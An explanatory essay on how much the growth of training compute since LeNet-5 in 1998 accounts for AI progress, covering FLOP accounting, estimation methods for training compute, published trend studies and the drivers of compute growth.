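# Does the Growth of Computing Power Since 1998 Explain Recent Progress in AI?

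## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

In machine learning, *compute* means how much computation a task uses, or the capacity to perform computation. AI developers have used more and more compute since the 1990s, and in that time AI systems have gone from reading handwritten digits to writing software and proving mathematical theorems. Researchers disagree about how much of this progress the growth in compute explains.

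*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a program that identifies handwritten digits in small images. Banks used it to read cheques. A procedure called backpropagation adjusted the program over many example images until its answers were mostly right, without anyone writing rules for telling a 4 from a 9. Developers still use the same basic procedure for the AI models of 2026. Since 1998, computers have become more than a million times faster, the amount of data has grown vastly, and researchers have had almost three decades of ideas about how to build and train such programs. Because these changes happened at the same time, it is hard to separate the effect of faster computers from the effect of new ideas.

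### How LeNet-5 learned to read digits

LeNet-5 is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many small ones. Each small function, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a curve that flattens at both ends. The result goes to neurons in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are called the network's *parameters*. With random parameters the network's output is noise, but changing only the parameters can make it recognise digits.

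The network has seven layers and 60,000 parameters, and it takes a grid of 32 by 32 pixels as input. Each neuron in the first layer connects to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it needs 25 weights and one constant. A sheet of 784 such neurons covers the image, and all of them share the same 26 numbers, so the sheet detects one feature, such as an edge, wherever it appears. The first layer has six of these sheets, with 156 parameters but 122,304 connections. A network that shares weights across an image in this way is called a *convolutional* network. The later layers blur the picture and combine the features, and the last one produces ten numbers, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit with the smallest number.

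Training requires examples with known answers. LeCun and colleagues put together 60,000 digits for training, some from US Census Bureau employees and some from high-school students, and set aside another 10,000 for testing. Training also requires a *loss*, which measures the network's prediction error as it trains, with lower values being better. For LeNet-5, the researchers designed a stylised 7-by-12-pixel picture of each digit. The second-to-last layer has 84 neurons, one for each pixel. In its simplest form, the loss on an image is the squared distance between the outputs of those 84 neurons and the picture of the correct digit.

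Gradient descent then brings the loss down. For each parameter there is a slope, which gives the direction and the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter rises slightly. Every step moves every parameter a short way downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. Finding 60,000 slopes one at a time would be far too slow, but backpropagation finds them all in one pass. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it. In the 1960s nobody knew how to train networks with many layers efficiently. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular,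 though others had found the basic idea earlier.

LeCun and colleagues corrected the parameters after each image and went through the training set 20 times, for a total of 1.2 million small corrections. This took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor. The finished network got 0.95% of the test digits wrong.

### From digits to text

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the correct next token. The loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training,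 in which the model learns to predict the tokens in a large amount of text. It uses backpropagation and gradient descent, as the training of LeNet-5 did.

Finding a bug or proving a lemma takes somewhat different skills from predicting text, so developers add further stages of training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. For mathematics or code, a program can often check success automatically, so nobody has to write an example solution. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in the newsletter Transformer, developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. As in pretraining, the parameters move along slopes, but the signal comes from the model's own attempts, which take additional computation to produce.

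### Counting computation

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total work is measured in FLOP, and speed in *FLOP/s*, or operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats the two as a stock and a flow, like the water in a bath and the rate at which it comes out of the tap. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, which can lead to mistakes. The petaFLOP/s-day, despite its name, is a unit of total work. It equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the amount a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

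*Training compute* is the number of FLOP spent on the final training run of a model, leaving out experiments beforehand and use afterwards. For a network like LeNet-5 anyone can work it out from the design. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research group fills in its database of AI models, gives the rule. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. The backward sweep costs about twice as much as the forward calculation, which multiplies the total by 3. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections in all:

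2 × 345,308 connections × 3 × 60,000 images × 20 passes ≈ 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP

Epoch AI's database lists a similar figure, 2.8 × 10¹². Spread over two and a half days, the total comes to about 12 million FLOP/s, or one operation for every 17 ticks of the processor's clock. Hardware rarely runs at its full rated speed. Even large modern training runs usually reach only 30 to 50% of the peak, so when a developer discloses its hardware but not its network, an estimate of the total has to assume a percentage. OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed 30% of that speed and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

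In a typical language model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of parameters can replace the number of connections, and the rule shortens to 6 × parameters × tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies this shortened rule to Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. LeNet-5 has almost six connections per parameter because its neurons share weights, so the shortened rule would give a total nearly six times too low.

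*Inference compute* is the number of FLOP a trained model uses when it answers or acts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, explains that inference has no backward sweep, so the compute falls to about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. LeNet-5 uses about 690,000 FLOP to read one digit, and training it took as much compute as reading 3.6 million digits. The cheque-reading system built around it handled several million cheques a day, so total inference compute probably overtook training compute within a day or so. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3-8B uses 16 billion FLOP per token, so writing a short paragraph of 155 tokens takes as much compute as the entire training of LeNet-5.

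Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference slightly less clear. The model uses inference to generate attempts at a task during training, but this counts towards training compute because it is part of the training run. Hard tasks can require a lot of compute, since every attempt uses some and a model might need a hundred attempts to produce one correct solution.

### Growth rates and doubling times

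Numbers like these call for a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal differences, and on a logarithmic one they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10¹² to 10¹³ takes up as much room as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴. Each such factor of ten is an *order of magnitude*. The training compute of Qwen3-8B is almost twelve orders of magnitude above that of LeNet-5. (That compares two networks with different jobs. It is not a trend.)

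Uncertainty in these estimates is also easiest to express in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range for each figure in its database. The range is a factor of 3 either way, about half an order of magnitude, for its best estimates, and a factor of 31 for those it labels speculative. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. An error of a factor of 31 doesn't change the broad picture across a range of twelve orders of magnitude, but it can easily make a comparison between two models from the same year unreliable.

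A quantity that grows by the same factor every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Some authors report the slope of that line as a yearly factor, and others as a doubling time. The conversion, for a yearly factor *g*, is

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log *g*

For growth of 5 times a year, this gives 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2 months. "Five times a year" means the quantity ends the year at five times its starting value, an increase of 400%.

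| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 24 months | 0.15 | 40 |
| 2 | 12 months | 0.30 | 20 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 6 months | 0.60 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 6 |

Seemingly small differences in the yearly growth factor compound over time. After six years, a quantity that doubles every year is 64 times as large, while one that grows fivefold every year is 15,625 times as large.

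Growth factors from separate causes multiply. If a developer buys twice as many chips as last year, and each chip is 2.5 times as fast, the developer's computing capacity rises fivefold. On a logarithmic scale these factors add, here as 0.3 and 0.4 orders of magnitude, which is why attempts to divide progress among its causes nearly always use logarithms.

### Two questions

"Is it all just compute?" can mean two things. The first question is how much of the improvement in AI since 1998 came from more compute, and how much came from better algorithms, better data and new kinds of training. The second is a forecasting question about whether more compute alone would be enough for human-level intelligence. People were already answering the second question in 1998, by comparing the speed of computers with estimates of the brain's computing power.

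Knowing how much compute contributed to past progress does not settle whether more compute would be enough to reach human level, or vice versa. More compute might account for nearly all progress so far and still not provide some ability that current methods lack. Or new ideas might account for most of that progress, and existing methods might still reach human level if run at a large enough scale.

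The causes are hard to separate even in the case of LeNet-5, although the evidence for answering the first question already exists. LeCun and colleagues also tested a plain network without shared weights. By the dimensions they give, it had about 240,000 parameters, four times as many as LeNet-5, yet it got 4.7% of the test digits wrong, which is evidence that ideas mattered. There is also evidence that size and data mattered. LeNet-4, a similar network with only 17,000 parameters, had a higher error rate (1.1%) than LeNet-5, and adding distorted copies of the training images lowered LeNet-5's error rate to 0.8%. The researchers also noted that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than anyone had, so nobody considered building one. They attributed the previous decade's progress to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases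 and more powerful learning methods, but did not try to say how much each had contributed.

The effects of faster chips and more data were still hard to separate in 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, won a major competition by a wide margin. Its design differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s, Understanding AI notes, but it had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. LeCun could not have trained such a network in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough. A faster chip alone would not have helped him much, since nobody had yet collected and labelled enough images to train the network.

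## How much computing power has grown, and how it is measured

ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, the world's fastest computer in 1998, had 9,152 processors, each with the same 200 MHz clock speed as the single processor that LeCun and colleagues used to train LeNet-5. If the work could have been divided perfectly among its processors, ASCI Red would have trained LeNet-5 in about two seconds. The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. ASCI Red would have needed 12 million years for that run, and LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of November 2026, would need about seven years.

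The computing power of the fastest supercomputer has grown roughly a millionfold since 1998. The amount of computing used in the largest training run has grown by far more than that, and the amount a dollar buys has grown by less.

| Quantity | 1998 | Latest figure | Growth | Average yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, measured speed | 1.34 × 10¹² FLOP/s (ASCI Red) | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (LineShine) | 1.6 million | 1.7 |
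| One processor, peak speed | 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s (Pentium Pro) | 6.0 × 10¹³ FLOP/s (LX2) | 300,000 | 1.6 |
| Price-performance | – | – | 2,400 to 70,000 (extrapolated) | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Largest training run | 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP (LeNet-5) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 |

### Where the growth factors come from

The supercomputer figures come from TOP500, a project that has ranked the world's most powerful computers since 1993. It tests them with High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. ASCI Red reached 1.338 × 10¹² FLOP/s on a system of 235,000 equations (TOP500, *ASCI Red*). Solving *n* equations takes about 2*n*³/3 operations, so the test ran for a little under two hours. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). It entered the list in June 2026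 and kept first place in November, when the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026).

LineShine has about 45,000 processors, only five times as many as ASCI Red, so most of the gain comes from the processors themselves. Dividing each machine's theoretical peak by its number of processors gives 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s for the Pentium Pro and 6.0 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for LineShine's LX2. A faster clock accounts for a factor of only about 8. The LX2 also has 304 cores, each a small processor in its own right, and each core performs 128 operations per clock tick, where the Pentium Pro performed one. Chips have become faster mainly by doing many operations at the same time. This suits neural networks, because the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, but it does little for a program in which every step needs the result of the previous one.

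*Price-performance*, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, has grown more slowly. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 2.5 years for GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train most AI models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate for AI chips since 2023, 1.49 times a year after inflation. In that period, price-performance barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The range in the table extrapolates each of these two rates over 28 years, and the true figure could lie outside it.

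Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A larger run may exist in 2026, since leading developers rarely disclose such figures, but a run ten times larger would add only one order of magnitude to the fourteen gained since 1998. LeNet-5 may not have been the largest run of 1998 either, but it was probably close. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted trend lines to AI models published between 1952 and 2022. At 1998, the lines pass through about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for a typical well-known model and 3 to 5 × 10¹² FLOP for a record-setting one.

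Training compute has grown about a hundred million times more than supercomputer speed because AI researchers went from using one processor for a few days in 1998 to using tens of thousands of chips for months by the 2020s. Training at that scale is very expensive.

### How numerical precision distorts comparisons

The supercomputer speeds in the table are for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Physical simulations often need that accuracy, but neural networks mostly don't. Gradient descent makes a huge number of small corrections, and rounding most of the numbers to three or four digits does little harm. Developers therefore now train large models mainly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 64-bit numbers, and the numbers take a quarter of the memory, so a chip of the same size can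 perform many more operations per second.

An operation counts as one FLOP however many bits its numbers have, so the same machine can have different speeds at different precisions. TOP500 publishes results for three tests: Linpack, HPL-MxP and HPCG. HPL-MxP allows lower precision for much of the work, and HPCG imitates programs that spend most of their time moving data to and from memory.

| Test | LineShine | El Capitan (United States) |
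|---|---|---|
| Linpack, 64-bit | 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 16.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| HPCG, data-intensive | 0.022 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 0.017 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

LineShine is faster than El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast in mixed precision because it has dedicated low-precision circuits and LineShine has none. Experts interviewed by Reuters therefore warned that first place on the list doesn't make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI work, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. LineShine's best result is 360 times its worst.

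The largest machines for AI don't appear in the top ten. Epoch AI gives their capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. It puts Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the site's peak would be about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a billion times the speed of ASCI Red. This comparison overstates the growth because it compares 16-bit operations with 64-bit ones and a theoretical peak with a measured speed.

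Whether a single chip has become a million times faster can depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the average peak speed of the chips AI researchers used each year. For 2021, the average is 1.05 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 3.66 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit, 35 times as high. The 64-bit figure is about 50,000 times the Pentium Pro's speed, and the 16-bit figure is 1.8 million times that speed.

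The same problem affects estimates of training compute, because Epoch AI does not adjust its database for precision. AlexNet's 32-bit operations in 2012 count the same as a recent language model's 16-bit operations. In 2021, chips were on average about six times as fast in 16-bit as in 32-bit arithmetic, so the switch explains less than one of the fourteen orders of magnitude of growth. Precision matters a lot when comparing chips from neighbouring years, but much less when measuring the growth of training runs since 1998.

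### Two ways to estimate training compute

Few developers publish the training compute of their models, so researchers usually have to estimate it. They can count the operations that the network's design requires, as in the calculation for LeNet-5. Or, as Epoch AI did for iGPT-L, they can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the *utilisation*, the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. When a developer has published enough detail, researchers can use both methods and compare the results.

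AlexNet is a good example. Its designers reported that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips. In a 2018 analysis called *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated its training compute by both methods. AlexNet needs about 750 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one image. It went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

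750 million × 2 FLOP × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The backward sweep accounts for two-thirds of this total because it requires two calculations in each layer, each taking about as many operations as the forward calculation. One gives the slopes of that layer's weights, and the other gives the error to pass back to the previous layer.

For the hardware method, Amodei and Hernandez took a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each chip and assumed a utilisation of 33%:

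2 chips × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The results are almost the same. Amodei and Hernandez's own figure for the count is slightly lower, 4.7 × 10¹⁷, because the inputs shown here are rounded. They repeated the comparison for other models:

| Model | Counting operations (FLOP) | Chips and time (FLOP) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.06 |
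| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.11 |
| VGG (images) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.17 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.24 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.47 |

The two methods' estimates for the five models differ by at most a factor of 1.5. But developers published details of all five, so the agreement is not evidence that estimates are reliable for models whose developers disclosed neither the design nor the hardware.

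For language models, researchers usually replace the full count with the shortened rule, 6 × parameters × tokens. Its accuracy can be checked on the Transformer, a neural network design for text that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The larger version in their paper had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, 7.5 billion tokens in all. The rule gives

6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

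Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference between this count and the rule's estimate comes from 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which convert each token into a list of numbers without any arithmetic. Leaving those parameters out lowers the rule's estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. The rule is more accurate for very large models because lookup tables hold a small share of their parameters.

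The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation. Chips often sit idle while they wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and this tends to get worse as a model is spread over more chips. Epoch AI's guide lists utilisation figures from real training runs, including about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Assuming 40% for both would give an error of a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3 and 1.4 for LaMDA. Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

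When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but the method assumes that better scores mean more compute, so its estimates can't be used as evidence that compute explains progress. Epoch AI marks these estimates so that researchers can leave them out, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* also shows which figures came from developers and which Epoch AI estimated.

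### What the trend studies found

Since 2018, several groups have plotted these estimates of training compute against publication date and fitted a growth rate. Their doubling times for the years after 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

The shortest estimate of the doubling time, 3.4 months, comes from Amodei and Hernandez. They used about 15 models that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Training compute in their sample grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in late 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In 2019 other OpenAI researchers extended the analysis back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. That roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip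 doubles about every two years.

The 300,000-fold figure depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current table lists that model at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulated games, so its total is unusually sensitive to what one counts and assumes. The largest run before 2018 in the same table is GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, at about 14,000 times AlexNet. That figure is also uncertain. Amodei and Hernandez reached a very similar estimate by starting from the research version of GNMT and multiplying by about 32 to account for the much larger amount of data used for the version Google put into service.

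Even so, the growth rate they reported is about right for the first few years, since a 14,000-fold increase in four years is about 11 times a year. Growth in the largest models' compute then nearly stopped. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose by only a third between September 2016 and August 2019, before several much larger models appeared within months. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov found a slowdown after adding seven newer models to the OpenAI data. In his data, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implied a doubling time of more than two years. With Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is nearly 500. The uncertain AlphaGo Zero estimate in the OpenAI data therefore made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

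Sevilla and colleagues used a much larger sample of 123 models. To qualify, a model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in some way, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. The researchers allowed for errors by refitting the trend 1,000 times on random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two. They divided the history into three eras:

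- From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months. This rests on only 19 models.
- From 2010, when researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips, it doubled every 5.7 months.
- From late 2015, a group of exceptionally large models from big companies started two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled every 9.9 months.

The change around 2010 is clear in the data and hardly depends on whether the new era starts in 2010 or 2012. The third era is more doubtful. The researchers first picked the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched their selection, and they said other interpretations were possible. Several early models in the group were AlphaGo systems, whose computing estimates have since fallen sharply.

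Their data also helps explain why their estimate differs from Amodei and Hernandez's. For the years between AlexNet and the end of 2017, Sevilla and colleagues' 31 models give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original 3.4. Extending the period to early 2022 raises it to 5.7 months. The earlier study had measured an unusually fast period, and many people projected its rate forward as if it were permanent. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), concluded that analyses based on the OpenAI figure had overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

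In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It dropped the "large-scale" category and defined a frontier model as one whose training run was among the ten largest when it was released. From 2010, training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models and 5.3 a year for frontier models. After 2018 the frontier rate fell to 4.2. That result leaves out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master. Including them, at the high estimates of the time, would have lowered the rate to 3.3.

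The computing power used to train language models grew faster, by 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, because they started out small. BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, used 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP when the largest image models already used close to 10²². By mid-2020 language models had caught up with the largest training runs of any kind, and growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5 times a year (90% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.3).

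Epoch AI's latest figures are similar. Its headline estimate is that the computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, while its fit to 428 models gives 4.7. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates a factor of 5 a year, with a range of 4 to 6.

| Study | Models | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | About 15, large for their time | 2012–2017 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
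| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone models | 1952–2010 | 1.5 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 4.3 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 | 3.7 months |
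| Epoch AI, current | 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI, current | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5 | 5.2 months |

One way to test a growth rate is to check it against later models. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year would put the largest run at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By July 2025, the same rates give a range of 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, which came out more than a year after Epoch AI published the rates, falls within that range at 5 × 10²⁶. The largest training runs have thus grown fairly close to 4 to 5 times a year for five years. The 2018 rate of 11.5 times a year would have predicted a run more than a hundred times larger than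 Grok 4's.

### Why the growth rates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Even models released days apart can differ greatly in training compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 11 July 2025, used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, released two days earlier. In Epoch AI's fit to notable models, the publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in training compute on a logarithmic scale. With so much scatter, a growth rate estimated from 15 models can depend heavily on which models are chosen, and a comparison of two hand-picked models can be even less reliable. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line for all models rises about 60 million-fold between 2010 and 2022. In the summary of the same study, they report that training compute grew by a factor of 10 billion over that period, which is closer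 to the ratio between the smallest training run of 2010 and the largest of 2022.

The right sample depends on the question. The ten largest training runs show what the best-funded developers can do. A broad sample of notable models shows what researchers in general are using, and includes many useful systems for biology or weather forecasting that never needed a large run. The growth rate of the largest runs is more relevant to what drove the most capable AI models.

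Undisclosed figures are a growing problem, because developers are most secretive about their largest models. Academic papers from the 2010s usually gave the network design and the hardware, which allowed checks like the one on AlexNet. For many recent commercial models, researchers must rely on press reports, benchmark scores or guesses about data centres. The measured frontier will be too low if a company keeps an enormous training run secret, but it can be too high if researchers assume that every new flagship model took more compute than the last. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

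All of these studies also leave out most of the compute used for research. A developer runs many experiments before the final training run, to test ideas and choose settings such as the learning rate, and some large runs fail. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run because papers seldom report the compute used for anything else. Amodei and Hernandez had another reason, which was that they expected the compute behind a single model to track its abilities better than a data centre's total capacity would.

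The boundary isn't always clear, however. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in the table above, used a program to search for a good design for an image-recognition network. It trained 12,800 small networks, and Amodei and Hernandez counted all of them as one training run. If the researchers had tried the 12,800 designs by hand and published only the best, counting only the final run would have given a figure thousands of times smaller.

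Counting only final training runs distorts growth rates only if the share of compute used for experiments changes. If a developer always uses three times as much compute on experiments as on final runs, both grow at the same yearly rate. The trend in final runs understates growth in the total compute behind AI progress if experiments take up a rising share, and overstates it if final runs do.

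## What drives the growth of training compute, and how long it can continue

A developer can put more compute into a final training run by using more chips, running them for longer, or using faster ones. Epoch AI measured how quickly each factor has grown since 2018, among models that ranked in the ten largest by training compute when they came out:

| Factor | Yearly growth | Share of the total |
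|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 27% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 times | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | – |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. The product of the factors' growth rates is lower than the direct measurement because some developers disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each rate comes from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, and the difference from 4.17 is well within the statistical error. Utilisation may also have risen slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

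*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, illustrates this growth with OpenAI's chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to give the company 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about 19 times as many chips, each about 8 times as fast, or roughly 160 times the computing speed in four years.

### Moore's law and spending

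In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, which people now call Moore's law. It describes what chip makers have achieved and isn't a law of physics. By shrinking transistors, chip makers fit more circuits on a chip of the same size, so for decades customers got far more computing for about the same price.

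A doubling every two years is growth of 1.41 times a year, the same rate as chip speed in the table. If training compute had grown only at that rate, it would have risen about 12,000-fold between LeNet-5 and Grok 4. The actual increase was 15 billion times larger than that.

Faster chips often cost more, so price-performance measures hardware's contribution better than speed does. According to Epoch AI, price-performance has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute for frontier language models. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending, which here includes longer training runs because they tie up the chips for longer. The exact share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind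 commissioned, puts cost growth at only 2.5 times a year. Even at that rate, spending would contribute more than twice as much as cheaper computing.

Chips can probably keep improving for some time, though the other factors have nearer limits. According to a theoretical analysis cited in the same report, AI hardware could improve at least another 50-fold, which would take about 11 years at a rate of 1.41 times a year.

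### How long a run can last

A developer who starts a long training run is stuck with the chips and methods available at the start, and a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI used this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. It assumed that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a certain date. Starting *L* years earlier gives *L* years of computing, but with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of 4.05 to the power *L*. The value of the run is then proportional to

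*L* / 4.05^*L*

This is highest when *L* = 1 / ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Since both rates of improvement are uncertain, the best length could be between 6 and 14 months. In other work, the group treats a year as the practical maximum.

Between 2020 and 2025, the length of frontier language models' training runs grew about 1.4 times a year, a rate that would have brought them to nine months in 2027. But Epoch AI reported that by September 2025 they seemed to have settled at around two months. Going from two months to nine would give a one-time 4.5-fold increase in training compute, which is less than one year's growth at the current rate. If runs have stopped getting longer, more and faster chips would together increase training compute by only 1.69 × 1.41 ≈ 2.4 times a year, unless developers add chips more quickly than before.

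### Money

A few very large technology companies provide much of the money for AI data centres. Their capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

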